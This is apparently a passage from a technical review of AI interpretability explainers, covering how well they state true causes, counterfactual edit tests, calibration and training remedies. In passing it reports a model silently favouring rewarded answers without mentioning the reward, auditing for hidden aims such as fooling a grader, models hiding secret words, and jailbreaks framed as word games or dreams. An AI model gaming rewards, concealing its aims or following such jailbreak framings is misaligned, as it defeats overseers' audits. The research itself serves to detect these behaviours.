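But the reconstructor also learns from Claude's guesses during the warm start. Suppose Claude wrote "softening bad news" whenever a letter contained "unfortunately". The reconstructor would learn to rebuild the matching activation from that phrase, whatever the activation does. Replacing the phrase with "estimating social class" would then lower the score, even if the new phrase described the activation's true purpose. So a claim about purpose can affect the score and still be false.

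The reward experiment doesn't settle this either, because the reward was written in the prompt, so "even numbers are rewarded" described the input as well as the model's state. A more demanding test would edit a claim about purpose that isn't stated in the input, such as the one about softening. Šekrst and Geld propose a check of this kind. If editing the claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim, and it should be marked as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether its next rejection letter is blunter.

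## Do explanations predict what happens when something is changed?

Šekrst and Geld propose checking an explanation with a counterfactual test. Researchers change the prompt, the activation or the explanation itself, and see whether the result is what the explanation implies.

Suppose a model is writing a rejection letter, and an explainer reports that the model is softening the news because the applicant mentioned a sick child. Removing the child from the prompt tests whether that detail causes the softness. If the letter stays just as soft, the explanation named the wrong cause. Changing the activation tests whether the state it encodes affects the output, since a model can represent the child without using that information. Changing the explanation, for example from "softening" to "stressing", tests whether its words correspond to a state that has the effects they describe. The model never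 reads the explanation, so researchers must first convert the edited text into an activation.

### Testing the labels of neurons

Researchers ran such tests on explanations before they began training explainers. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose these at random from the labels that scored at least 0.8, which were supposedly the best.

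The first test checked whether each neuron fired where its label predicted. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but did not fire on "Thursday" in another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

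Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate. Each score came from only ten excerpts, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the ten excerpts would almost never include "2001", so the mistake would rarely lower the score.

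The researchers then tested whether GPT-2 XL used what the labels described, since a network can contain a neuron that responds to years without using it to produce an answer. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They would run it on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's value, and replace the neuron's value in the 2023 run with it. If the model used the neuron to determine the year, the answer should change to 2001.

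They found no task in which changing one neuron this way altered the model's behaviour, so they swapped the values of whole groups. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities. Groups chosen by their labels had about as much effect as groups chosen at random, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words had a much larger effect, so some neurons did affect the tasks, but GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify them.

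Part of the trouble may be that a single neuron is too small a unit to explain, as Huang and colleagues suspect. Learned explainers avoid this by reading a whole activation, but they can still give vague explanations, which make no definite prediction. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover toppings or all Italian food, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

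### Editing the explanation

Researchers can test a natural language autoencoder's explanation by rewriting it, because the reconstructor can turn the new text into an activation. In a rhyming experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers ran the verbalizer on the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, and the explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

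They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. If z is the original explanation, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, the difference between the two rebuilt activations is

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They added this difference to the target's own activation, h, at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

As before, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers choose α, which sets the strength of the push. When α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

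At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the ends of the lines, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the activation at the line break can influence a word Opus writes several words later, and that the edited text pushed that word in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that Opus had been planning "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might change the ending whatever the original plan was. The formula also scales Δ to a fixed length, so the push would have been just as strong even if "rabbit" had made only a tiny difference to the reconstruction.

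A stricter test is to replace the target's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus autoencoder may therefore have been reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction may be too rough.

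Besides mentioning the rabbit, the explanation of the line break quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. The researchers did not change these invented details, so they appeared in both versions of the explanation and their contributions should have largely cancelled in the subtraction. A successful edit is therefore evidence only for the words that the researchers changed.

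In the experiment that changed "rewarded" to "penalized", a short formula in the system prompt specified a reward for even numbers. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. With it, Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula and averaged the resulting differences. Adding this average made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

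Although the edit didn't refer to odd numbers, Opus also gives them when there is no reward, so an edit that only weakened its representation of the formula would have had the same effect as one that made it represent a penalty. The random vector controls for general disruption but not for this weakening. One could instead ask Opus for any whole number. If it represented a penalty, it should then avoid even numbers more than it does with no formula.

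The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model. In both experiments, the edited words may identify a state that matters without correctly explaining what it does.

### Editing the text before the activation

Changing the text the target model reads can test whether an explanation changes as it should. Jakkli and colleagues took cases where an activation oracle had correctly reported why Qwen was about to backtrack. They rewrote Qwen's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to backtrack, but left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle received.

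In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b². The researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit. Both versions then continued with a full stop and "Wait", and the oracle received activations for only those tokens. Its answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to checking digits.

However, the phrase "units digit" came just before those tokens. Across 15 edited traces, every correct change in the oracle's answers repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it received. The answers were grounded, since different activations changed them, but text inversion could have produced all of them. The test was small, and many other edits made Qwen stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason.

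### Predicting the effect of an edit

Edits to the prompt are also the basis of the test in which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that explainers gave Opus 4.8 no help. The true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown, but researchers can measure what happens when they remove a suspected cause. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviours and runs the experiments automatically. To build the test, it worked as follows:

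1. The target model answered each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts came from real conversations between users and a chatbot.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour it wrote a yes-or-no question that could detect it in a single answer, and this question stayed the same from then on.
3. An agent running on Opus 4.6 carried out roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment it edited the prompt and collected 30 new answers, and another model counted how many showed the behaviour.
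4. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's conclusion, from 1 to 10. The researchers kept investigations with an average score of at least 8.

One investigation concerned a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. The names had apparently led Gemma to treat "max" as the largest possible result.

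Another investigation resembles Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers. A version of Qwen had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, Qwen chose it every time, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 answers. Smith and Miller's objection is weaker here because the researchers could repeat one model's choice many times and change only the order.

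#### Three tools that did not help

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims with changes in between. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had selected those edits as worth trying.

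A predictor model then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other predictors could also use one of three tools to read the target's activations, up to five times per claim. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma; guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
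| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing Opus more tool calls didn't help, nor did having another model try overnight to improve the instructions. The tools also gave no advantage when Qwen3-8B was the target.

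Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's explanations, which don't depend on how well a predictor asks questions. For three of 479 true claims (0.6%), at least one explanation that Opus had read stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Checking explanations for every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%.

Weaker hints were common. At least one explanation supported the suspected cause for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. The hints also mostly repeated what Opus could find in the transcript, and adding them to its predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001.

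Opus seems to have treated missing information as evidence that an edit would have no effect. When access to the autoencoder changed Opus's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, an omission from the explanations helped Opus make a better prediction. Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus estimated how likely Gemma was to change its advice if the prompt specified that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The explanations didn't mention which models can generate text, so Opus correctly lowered its estimate. But this inference is risky, because explanations often leave out things the target model has learned, as they did with the secret words.

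In another case the explanations misled Opus. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The explanations described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Xqc is a famous streamer, and Gemma's activations may well have represented that, in which case the explanations accurately described Gemma's internal state but suggested the wrong cause.

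#### What the test may miss

The test may underrate the tools, partly because predictors can't change anything. If they could edit the prompt or the activations, they would come close to running the experiment they are supposed to predict. But this rule also excludes edits like the one from "rabbit" to "mouse", which are some of the best evidence for autoencoders. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so it isn't clear how high a perfect tool would score.

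Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In a shorter account of the work, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer representations. They also note that auditors often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. But a claim about belief often implies a claim about cause, and they treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". This matters for audits where nobody can test the claim by experiment.

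The test also gives no credit to a true explanation that only repeats the transcript.

Bazzani and Mossing avoid that difficulty by withholding the transcript from the judge. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. Sometimes Qwen chose that wrong option but answered correctly when the researchers removed the mark, so the mark had influenced its answer. In other cases it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark.

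The test used 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Opus 4.8 received an explanation of Qwen's activation at the last black square, along with 48 labelled explanations from other cases, and estimated the probability that the mark had influenced the answer. In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar questions but asked only whether the marks indicated correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

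Scores improved only during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Changes to the training recipe that helped on most of the other tests didn't help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and that the explanations may already convey whatever information there is. This seems plausible, because answering doesn't obviously require Qwen to compute what it would have answered without the mark. Even a good score would not have shown that the explanations stated the cause, because the 48 examples could have helped Opus recognise typical features of each kind of case.

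### Training on the results of experiments

If explainers rarely state causes, researchers can try training them on measured causes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with two kinds of experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

The first is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the target with an activation from another run, much as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. For example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers replace its activations for one token, across a block of layers, with an average from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The answer may stay "France" or change to "Italy", depending on the token and the layers. The explainer receives the text, the inserted activation and its location, and learns to predict whether the answer will change and, if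 so, to what.

The second is input ablation, or removing part of the input. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer learns to predict how the target would answer without the hint.

For each target, the researchers trained one explainer from a copy of the target and another from a different model. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

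| Target | Experiment | Explainer made from the target | Explainer made from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Qwen without this training got 5.0% right on patching and 8.9% on removing hints, so training made the largest difference. But the explainer made from the target did better in all four comparisons. Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can.

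Reading activations may account for little of this advantage. The explainer receives no activations for the hint questions. For patching, an explainer trained without the activation got 59.9% right, compared with 64.0% with it, and still beat the Llama explainer that had the activation. A copy of Qwen processes the question with much the same weights as Qwen, so it can partly work out what Qwen would answer. The copy is therefore useful for predicting Qwen, but it can do this without finding privileged information in an activation.

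An exact copy of the target may not make a much better explainer than a close relative. In a related task, explainers described features that sparse autoencoders found in Llama-3.1-8B. An explainer made from Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did about as well as one made from Llama-3.1-8B itself, and both did better than one made from Qwen. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that an explainer works better when its activations resemble the target's.

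#### Models trained with CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 37,000 CHIVE claims and a 397-billion-parameter one on about 40,000. The models read transcripts of their own answers instead of activations, and answered yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on behaviours they had not trained on, reaching about the same AUC as Opus 4.8 given the same transcripts. They also improved on questions about hints, which their training hadn't targeted.

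The models showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. This conflicts with the results of Li, Guo and colleagues, who used largely the same pair of models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the behaviours are so varied.

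The difference between the tasks could also matter, because a copy of Qwen can roughly predict a one-letter answer without a hint by answering the question itself, but has no such shortcut for many CHIVE claims. For instance, Gemma turned a headline about an actor's generosity to "the crew" into a story about secret charity work, but stopped when "crew" was changed to "fans". A model would have to imagine many long answers to both versions before it could answer yes or no.

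Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also trained the models to explain the causes of their behaviour in their own words. Such explanations would be more useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a cause. The results were mixed. On the hint questions, the larger model's accuracy in attributing its answers to a hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's accuracy did not improve.

In some of those questions, the user gave an opinion and then asked for a moral verdict. Before training, the smaller model's explanations almost never cited the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict. After training, they did so 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% when it hadn't. The model had learned to name a plausible cause, but its explanations gave almost no information about whether that cause had affected the verdict.

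For other behaviours, the researchers gave the trained models' explanations to five readers of different abilities and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest readers, but the strongest predicted better from the transcript alone, because the explanations confidently named specific causes and were often wrong.

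## What reduces confabulation?

The models that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained to explain their own behaviour often named the wrong cause with full confidence. Some remedies filter an explainer's finished answers to try to help readers tell which ones to ignore. Others change how researchers train the explainer, and one changes the target model.

### Keeping only repeated answers

An explainer's output is partly random, so it can give different answers to the same question about the same activation. Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by agreement. They asked an oracle ten times for a Taboo model's secret word and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten responses matched. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right.

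At those rates, in 1,000 cases the filter would cut the wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but it would also cut the right answers from 466 to about 183. It takes ten times the computation.

Agreement is one way to measure confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared it with four others. They wanted a score that is calibrated, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They used the Taboo task again, with 20 secret words, oracles for four open models, and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The methods were:

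- the probability the oracle gave to the words of its answer
- the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was
- the probability of "very high" when the oracle had to pick one of five confidence labels
- forced choice, in which the oracle could answer only with one of the 20 secret words, and the probability of its top word was the confidence

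The table gives results for two of the oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence. AUC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Temperature controls how varied the sampled answers are.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: error | Qwen3-8B: AUC | Qwen3.6-27B: error | Qwen3.6-27B: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
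| Probability of the answer | 0.255 | 0.840 | 0.131 | 0.835 |
| Agreement, temperature 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.829 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Agreement, temperature 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.824 | 0.103 | 0.812 |
| Written number | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.753 | 0.404 |
| "Very high" label | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.069 | 0.778 |
| Forced choice | 0.078 | 0.940 | 0.080 | 0.936 |

Forced choice, in which the oracle had to pick from a list of 20 words, separated right answers from wrong ones best on all four oracles. It also raised the oracles' accuracy, from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers had named none of the 20 words. The oracle had instead written "secret" or "password", often copied from its own question, or had written nothing. Under forced choice, it found the right word in roughly a third to a half of these cases, so it had often recovered more from the activations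 than its free-text answer showed.

An auditor who has no list of possible answers can't use forced choice. For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among sampled answers, at a temperature chosen to suit the oracle. The confidence scores the oracle wrote were useless, because they were almost always "100" on Gemma-2-9B and were higher on average for wrong answers on Qwen3.6-27B.

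#### Why calibration needs known answers

Researchers can check whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time only if they know which answers are right. They can also use known answers to correct a badly calibrated score, but this can make a worthless score look good. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction to the written confidence scores on a random half of the Qwen3-8B samples, the calibration error on the other half fell from 0.579 to 0.009. The corrected scores still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correction presumably lowered the error by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the oracle's overall accuracy.

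The correction also transferred poorly. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted it on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error was still about 0.22, because some words are much harder to recover than others. In a real audit, the practice cases would differ even more from the case being investigated. An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no examples of it, and a score that works for "moon" and "blue" may not work for a plan to deceive a grader. The researchers call this the hardest case and suggest using confidence only to decide which answers to check first.

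Agreement, like the recurrence of themes in an autoencoder's explanations, measures consistency rather than truth. The oracle that answered 10 or 12 to nearly every sum would probably have passed an agreement filter. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with a blind spot for a secret word were usually confident in their wrong answers.

### Teaching an explainer to abstain

A filter discards answers after the explainer has written them. Researchers have also trained ordinary language models to withhold unreliable answers themselves. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training data that reflects what a model can and cannot reliably produce, so the model learns to leave out what it would probably get wrong. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* describes a method that needs less compute and trains part of a single layer. It reduced hallucinations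 by about 30% to 40% on short factual questions.

There seems to be no published equivalent for activation explainers, although *Current activation oracles are hard to use* recommends training oracles for calibration. These methods would need careful adaptation. Researchers can teach an ordinary model when to abstain by comparing its answers with the right ones, but an explainer rewarded for answering whenever it was right would learn to supply Alice's home country from its own knowledge, with even more confidence than before.

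Invented facts would make better training material because they are hard to guess. An explainer could be trained on activations from targets that had learned an invented fact about Gravos Brixuna and from targets that hadn't, with "I can't tell" as the correct answer for the second group. The explainer would probably need many different targets. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to ignore the secrets that their training targets were hiding, so a narrow set might teach the explainer to abstain at the wrong times.

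### Rewarding true claims

Training a natural language autoencoder doesn't directly reward true explanations, so an obvious remedy is to add such a reward. Bazzani and Mossing call this factuality supervision. After the usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained their autoencoder for 50 more with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge received the text up to the activation, four possible continuations of it, and the group of explanations the verbalizer had written for that activation. It scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score most, and invented claims lowered it heavily.

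If s is the judge's score, the verbalizer's reward rose by

β(s − 5)/4

Bazzani and Mossing set β so that the judge's score accounted for about half the variation in the reward and reconstruction accounted for the rest. The explanations' checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the verbalizer detected fewer of the concepts that the researchers had added to Qwen's activations.

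An earlier attempt used the judge throughout training. This also reduced false claims, but largely by making the explanations vaguer. For the Korean-language event, the ordinary verbalizer had named the wrong universities, while the supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". That description contains nothing false, but it omits most of what a reader would want to know. Using the judge for fifty rounds at the end increased vagueness much less, raising a judge's vagueness rating from 3.2 to 3.6.

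The verbalizer became vague even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for true but empty statements. A likely reason is that the activation contained too little information about the details. If the verbalizer can't recover the university's name, a guess will usually lower its score, so it does best by leaving the name out. Some of this vagueness may accurately reflect a poor signal. It becomes a problem when the verbalizer also stops mentioning details it could have recovered.

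Bauer and colleagues had less success training an oracle on a judge's preferences, which they tried in two ways. In the first, the oracle often collapsed into giving much the same kind of answer every time. In the second, the judge also considered whether an answer changed when the oracle received activations from a different context, which comes close to rewarding grounded claims directly. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others. They found that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

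To improve grounding, Dingeto trained a verbalizer with a reward that was higher when changing one clause of its output lowered the reconstruction score. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units used to calculate the reward.

### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor's task without adding truth to the reward. They argue that rewarding the reconstruction of a single activation leaves some true information unrewarded, even if the reconstructor is perfect.

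Their example has four possible activations, equally likely and each of length 1: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). If the real activation points right and the verbalizer writes "horizontal", the description is true and rules out half the possibilities.

The reconstructor must now output one activation of length 1. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the error is 2 in both cases. Every other direction also averages 2. The average error is also 2 without any explanation, so the explanation "horizontal" doesn't reduce it.

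The general rule takes two steps. Let h be the activation and u the reconstructor's output. Because both have length 1,

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u

where h·u is largest when the two point the same way. Now let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that could have led to the explanation z. The average error is 2 − 2μ(z)·u, which is lowest when u points in the direction of μ(z). The best achievable loss is therefore

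2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The explanation affects this loss only through the average μ(z). Right and left average to zero, so the explanation "horizontal" leaves the loss at 2, while "right" would reduce it to 0.

#### Removing noise

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the explanation. The blurred copy is

x = ah + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, so a larger b means a noisier copy. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was.

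In their example, the original activation points right, and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), ignoring the scaling by a. This is almost as close to "up" as to "right". With b/a at 0.6, the best estimate of the original without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), for a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" was worthless for rebuilding a point, but it is very useful here because it rules out "up". The best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls below 0.01.

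The verbalizer's reward adds up the error over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, E averages over random noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) measures how clear the copy is. Intermediate noise levels matter most, because the reconstructor hardly needs the explanation when the copy is almost clean, and the task is again to guess the average when the copy is pure noise. With ideal reconstructors, knowing whether the activation is horizontal or vertical raises the average reward by about log 2, which is one bit, the information needed to halve the possibilities.

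#### What changed

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on three models. Each cell shows the result for the standard version first, then for Flow-NLA. The last column is the behaviour score from their utility tests.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 74.9% → 72.9% |
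| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 82.4% → 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 73.6% → 69.6% |

Most claims still fail with Flow-NLA. It mainly prevents the rise in failed claims that occurs during standard training, keeping the rate near or below its level after the warm start.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from vagueness alone. The judge did about as well as before at identifying properties of the text and picking its true continuation. On the harder test with pairs of similar texts, Flow-NLA matched the standard version for Apertus and did slightly worse for the other two models. The explanations may have lost a little specific information, but much less than one would expect if they had only become vaguer.

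The reason false claims became rarer is less clear. The four-direction example shows that standard training leaves some true information unrewarded, but not that noise removal penalises falsehoods. Perhaps a broad, true statement now earns enough reward that a specific guess would add less. Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. Denamganaï's argument about swapped words also applies, because the reconstructor could undo a consistent swap before it removed the noise. Part of the result may also come from other differences between the two versions, such as Flow-NLA's use of a slowly updated average of the reconstructor to score explanations.

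### Better questions and more activations

Activation oracles have no reconstructor, so Bauer and colleagues worked on the oracles' training data and inputs. They first replaced the LatentQA questions, which they suspected were rewarding guesses.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new questions by splitting Qwen's written reasoning on a problem into two parts and asking about the second. The oracle had to answer from activations in the first part. Sonnet was told to choose questions that could not be answered from the first part's text but plausibly could be from its activations. This was the largest single improvement, raising the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310 on a set of tests where 0 is chance.

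The full recipe reached 0.435. It also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and trained the oracle to predict Qwen's own writing instead of web pages. Doubling the strength of the activations fed into the oracle made little difference overall, but it raised the score for avoiding hallucination from about 79% to 85%. Specificity also improved, from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is again chance. The oracle thus became both less vague and less prone to invention, though it is still far from precise. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal" and warn that judges are noisy on open-ended answers.

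Hallucinations also fell roughly in line with the increase in activations the oracle received. This makes sense if the relevant information is spread over many tokens. But extra activations also make the text easier to recover, and an explainer that repeats the text will make few false claims while revealing little about the target. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an autoencoder the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version, although its scores on their other tests didn't fall much.

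### Answering through a few concepts

An auditor could judge a doubtful answer more easily if they could see what the explainer based it on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a two-part explainer for this purpose. The encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned concepts and passes on only the 16 that match best. The decoder, a further-trained copy of the target, receives those concepts and a question, but not the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful in general. The researchers trained both parts to predict the next words of web pages, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumed about its users.

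The decoder can still confabulate. But each answer depends on a short list of concepts, and another model wrote a description of each concept based on the texts where that concept was most active.

Huang and colleagues tested a decoder on 50 harmful requests that the target, Llama-3.1-8B, had refused. Llama's refusals usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the answer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts included "legal or formal contexts".

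They treat this as corroboration, but it is weak evidence. The same description begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on a lot of ordinary text. It was also present in nearly all the cases, including the half where the decoder didn't mention liability. Running the same check on harmless requests would show whether the concept was related to refusing.

Their other example, Llama's frequent answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, has better support. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of these cases, and date-related concepts were among the most strongly active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. That experiment gives a reason to think dates were part of the cause, which a list of active concepts can't do alone.

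A limit of 16 concepts can also be too low. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder recognised that a user had tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was part of a word game with three characters, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. But when the request was part of a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time with 16 concepts, and every other method was below 30%. Removing the limit also removes the short list that an auditor would want to inspect. Huang and colleagues didn't count false claims, so it isn't known whether the limit makes answers more accurate.

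### Training the target to be readable

An explainer can't report details that are missing from the activation or too faint to read. Dingeto therefore changes the target. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches small classifiers to one of the target's layers during training. Each classifier predicts a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a certain word has just appeared. The target learns to make these predictions succeed while it continues to learn to predict text:

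total loss = language loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the chosen facts matter.

In the artificial stories about characters like Mia, a probe could then read the chosen details perfectly, and a newly trained verbalizer stated them correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared. The target's prediction loss on text rose by only 0.001 nats, so it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

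Results were more modest on Pythia-160M, which Dingeto trained to keep 64 chosen words readable. A probe detected them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The training reduced the correct token's probability by about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words the reduction was 13% to 18%. Of the words that a new verbalizer stated, 44% were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. The rest were false, even though a probe could read the information from the same activation.

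This makes the probe a useful check on the verbalizer. On the RECAP model, a probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model. It also kept working on explanations edited to raise their reconstruction scores.

Dingeto always fits a new probe for these checks instead of using the classifiers from training. In one run with 512 words, the classifiers lowered their loss by predicting that every word was absent, which was nearly always correct because each word was rare. A new probe showed that the words had not become readable at all.

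The probe can also abstain. In the story experiments, it settled a claim only when its confidence was above 90%. It settled 37% of the claims about the chosen details on the ordinary target and all of them on the RECAP target.

But RECAP covers only content chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than it did on the ordinary model. Developers also have to build RECAP into training and keep using it, because the chosen content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training without it.

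### Effects on claims about reasoning

The evidence for most of these remedies comes from claims that someone can check against a text or a planted word. Lek and colleagues' judge skipped claims about hidden computation, so the lower rates for Flow-NLA don't cover those claims.

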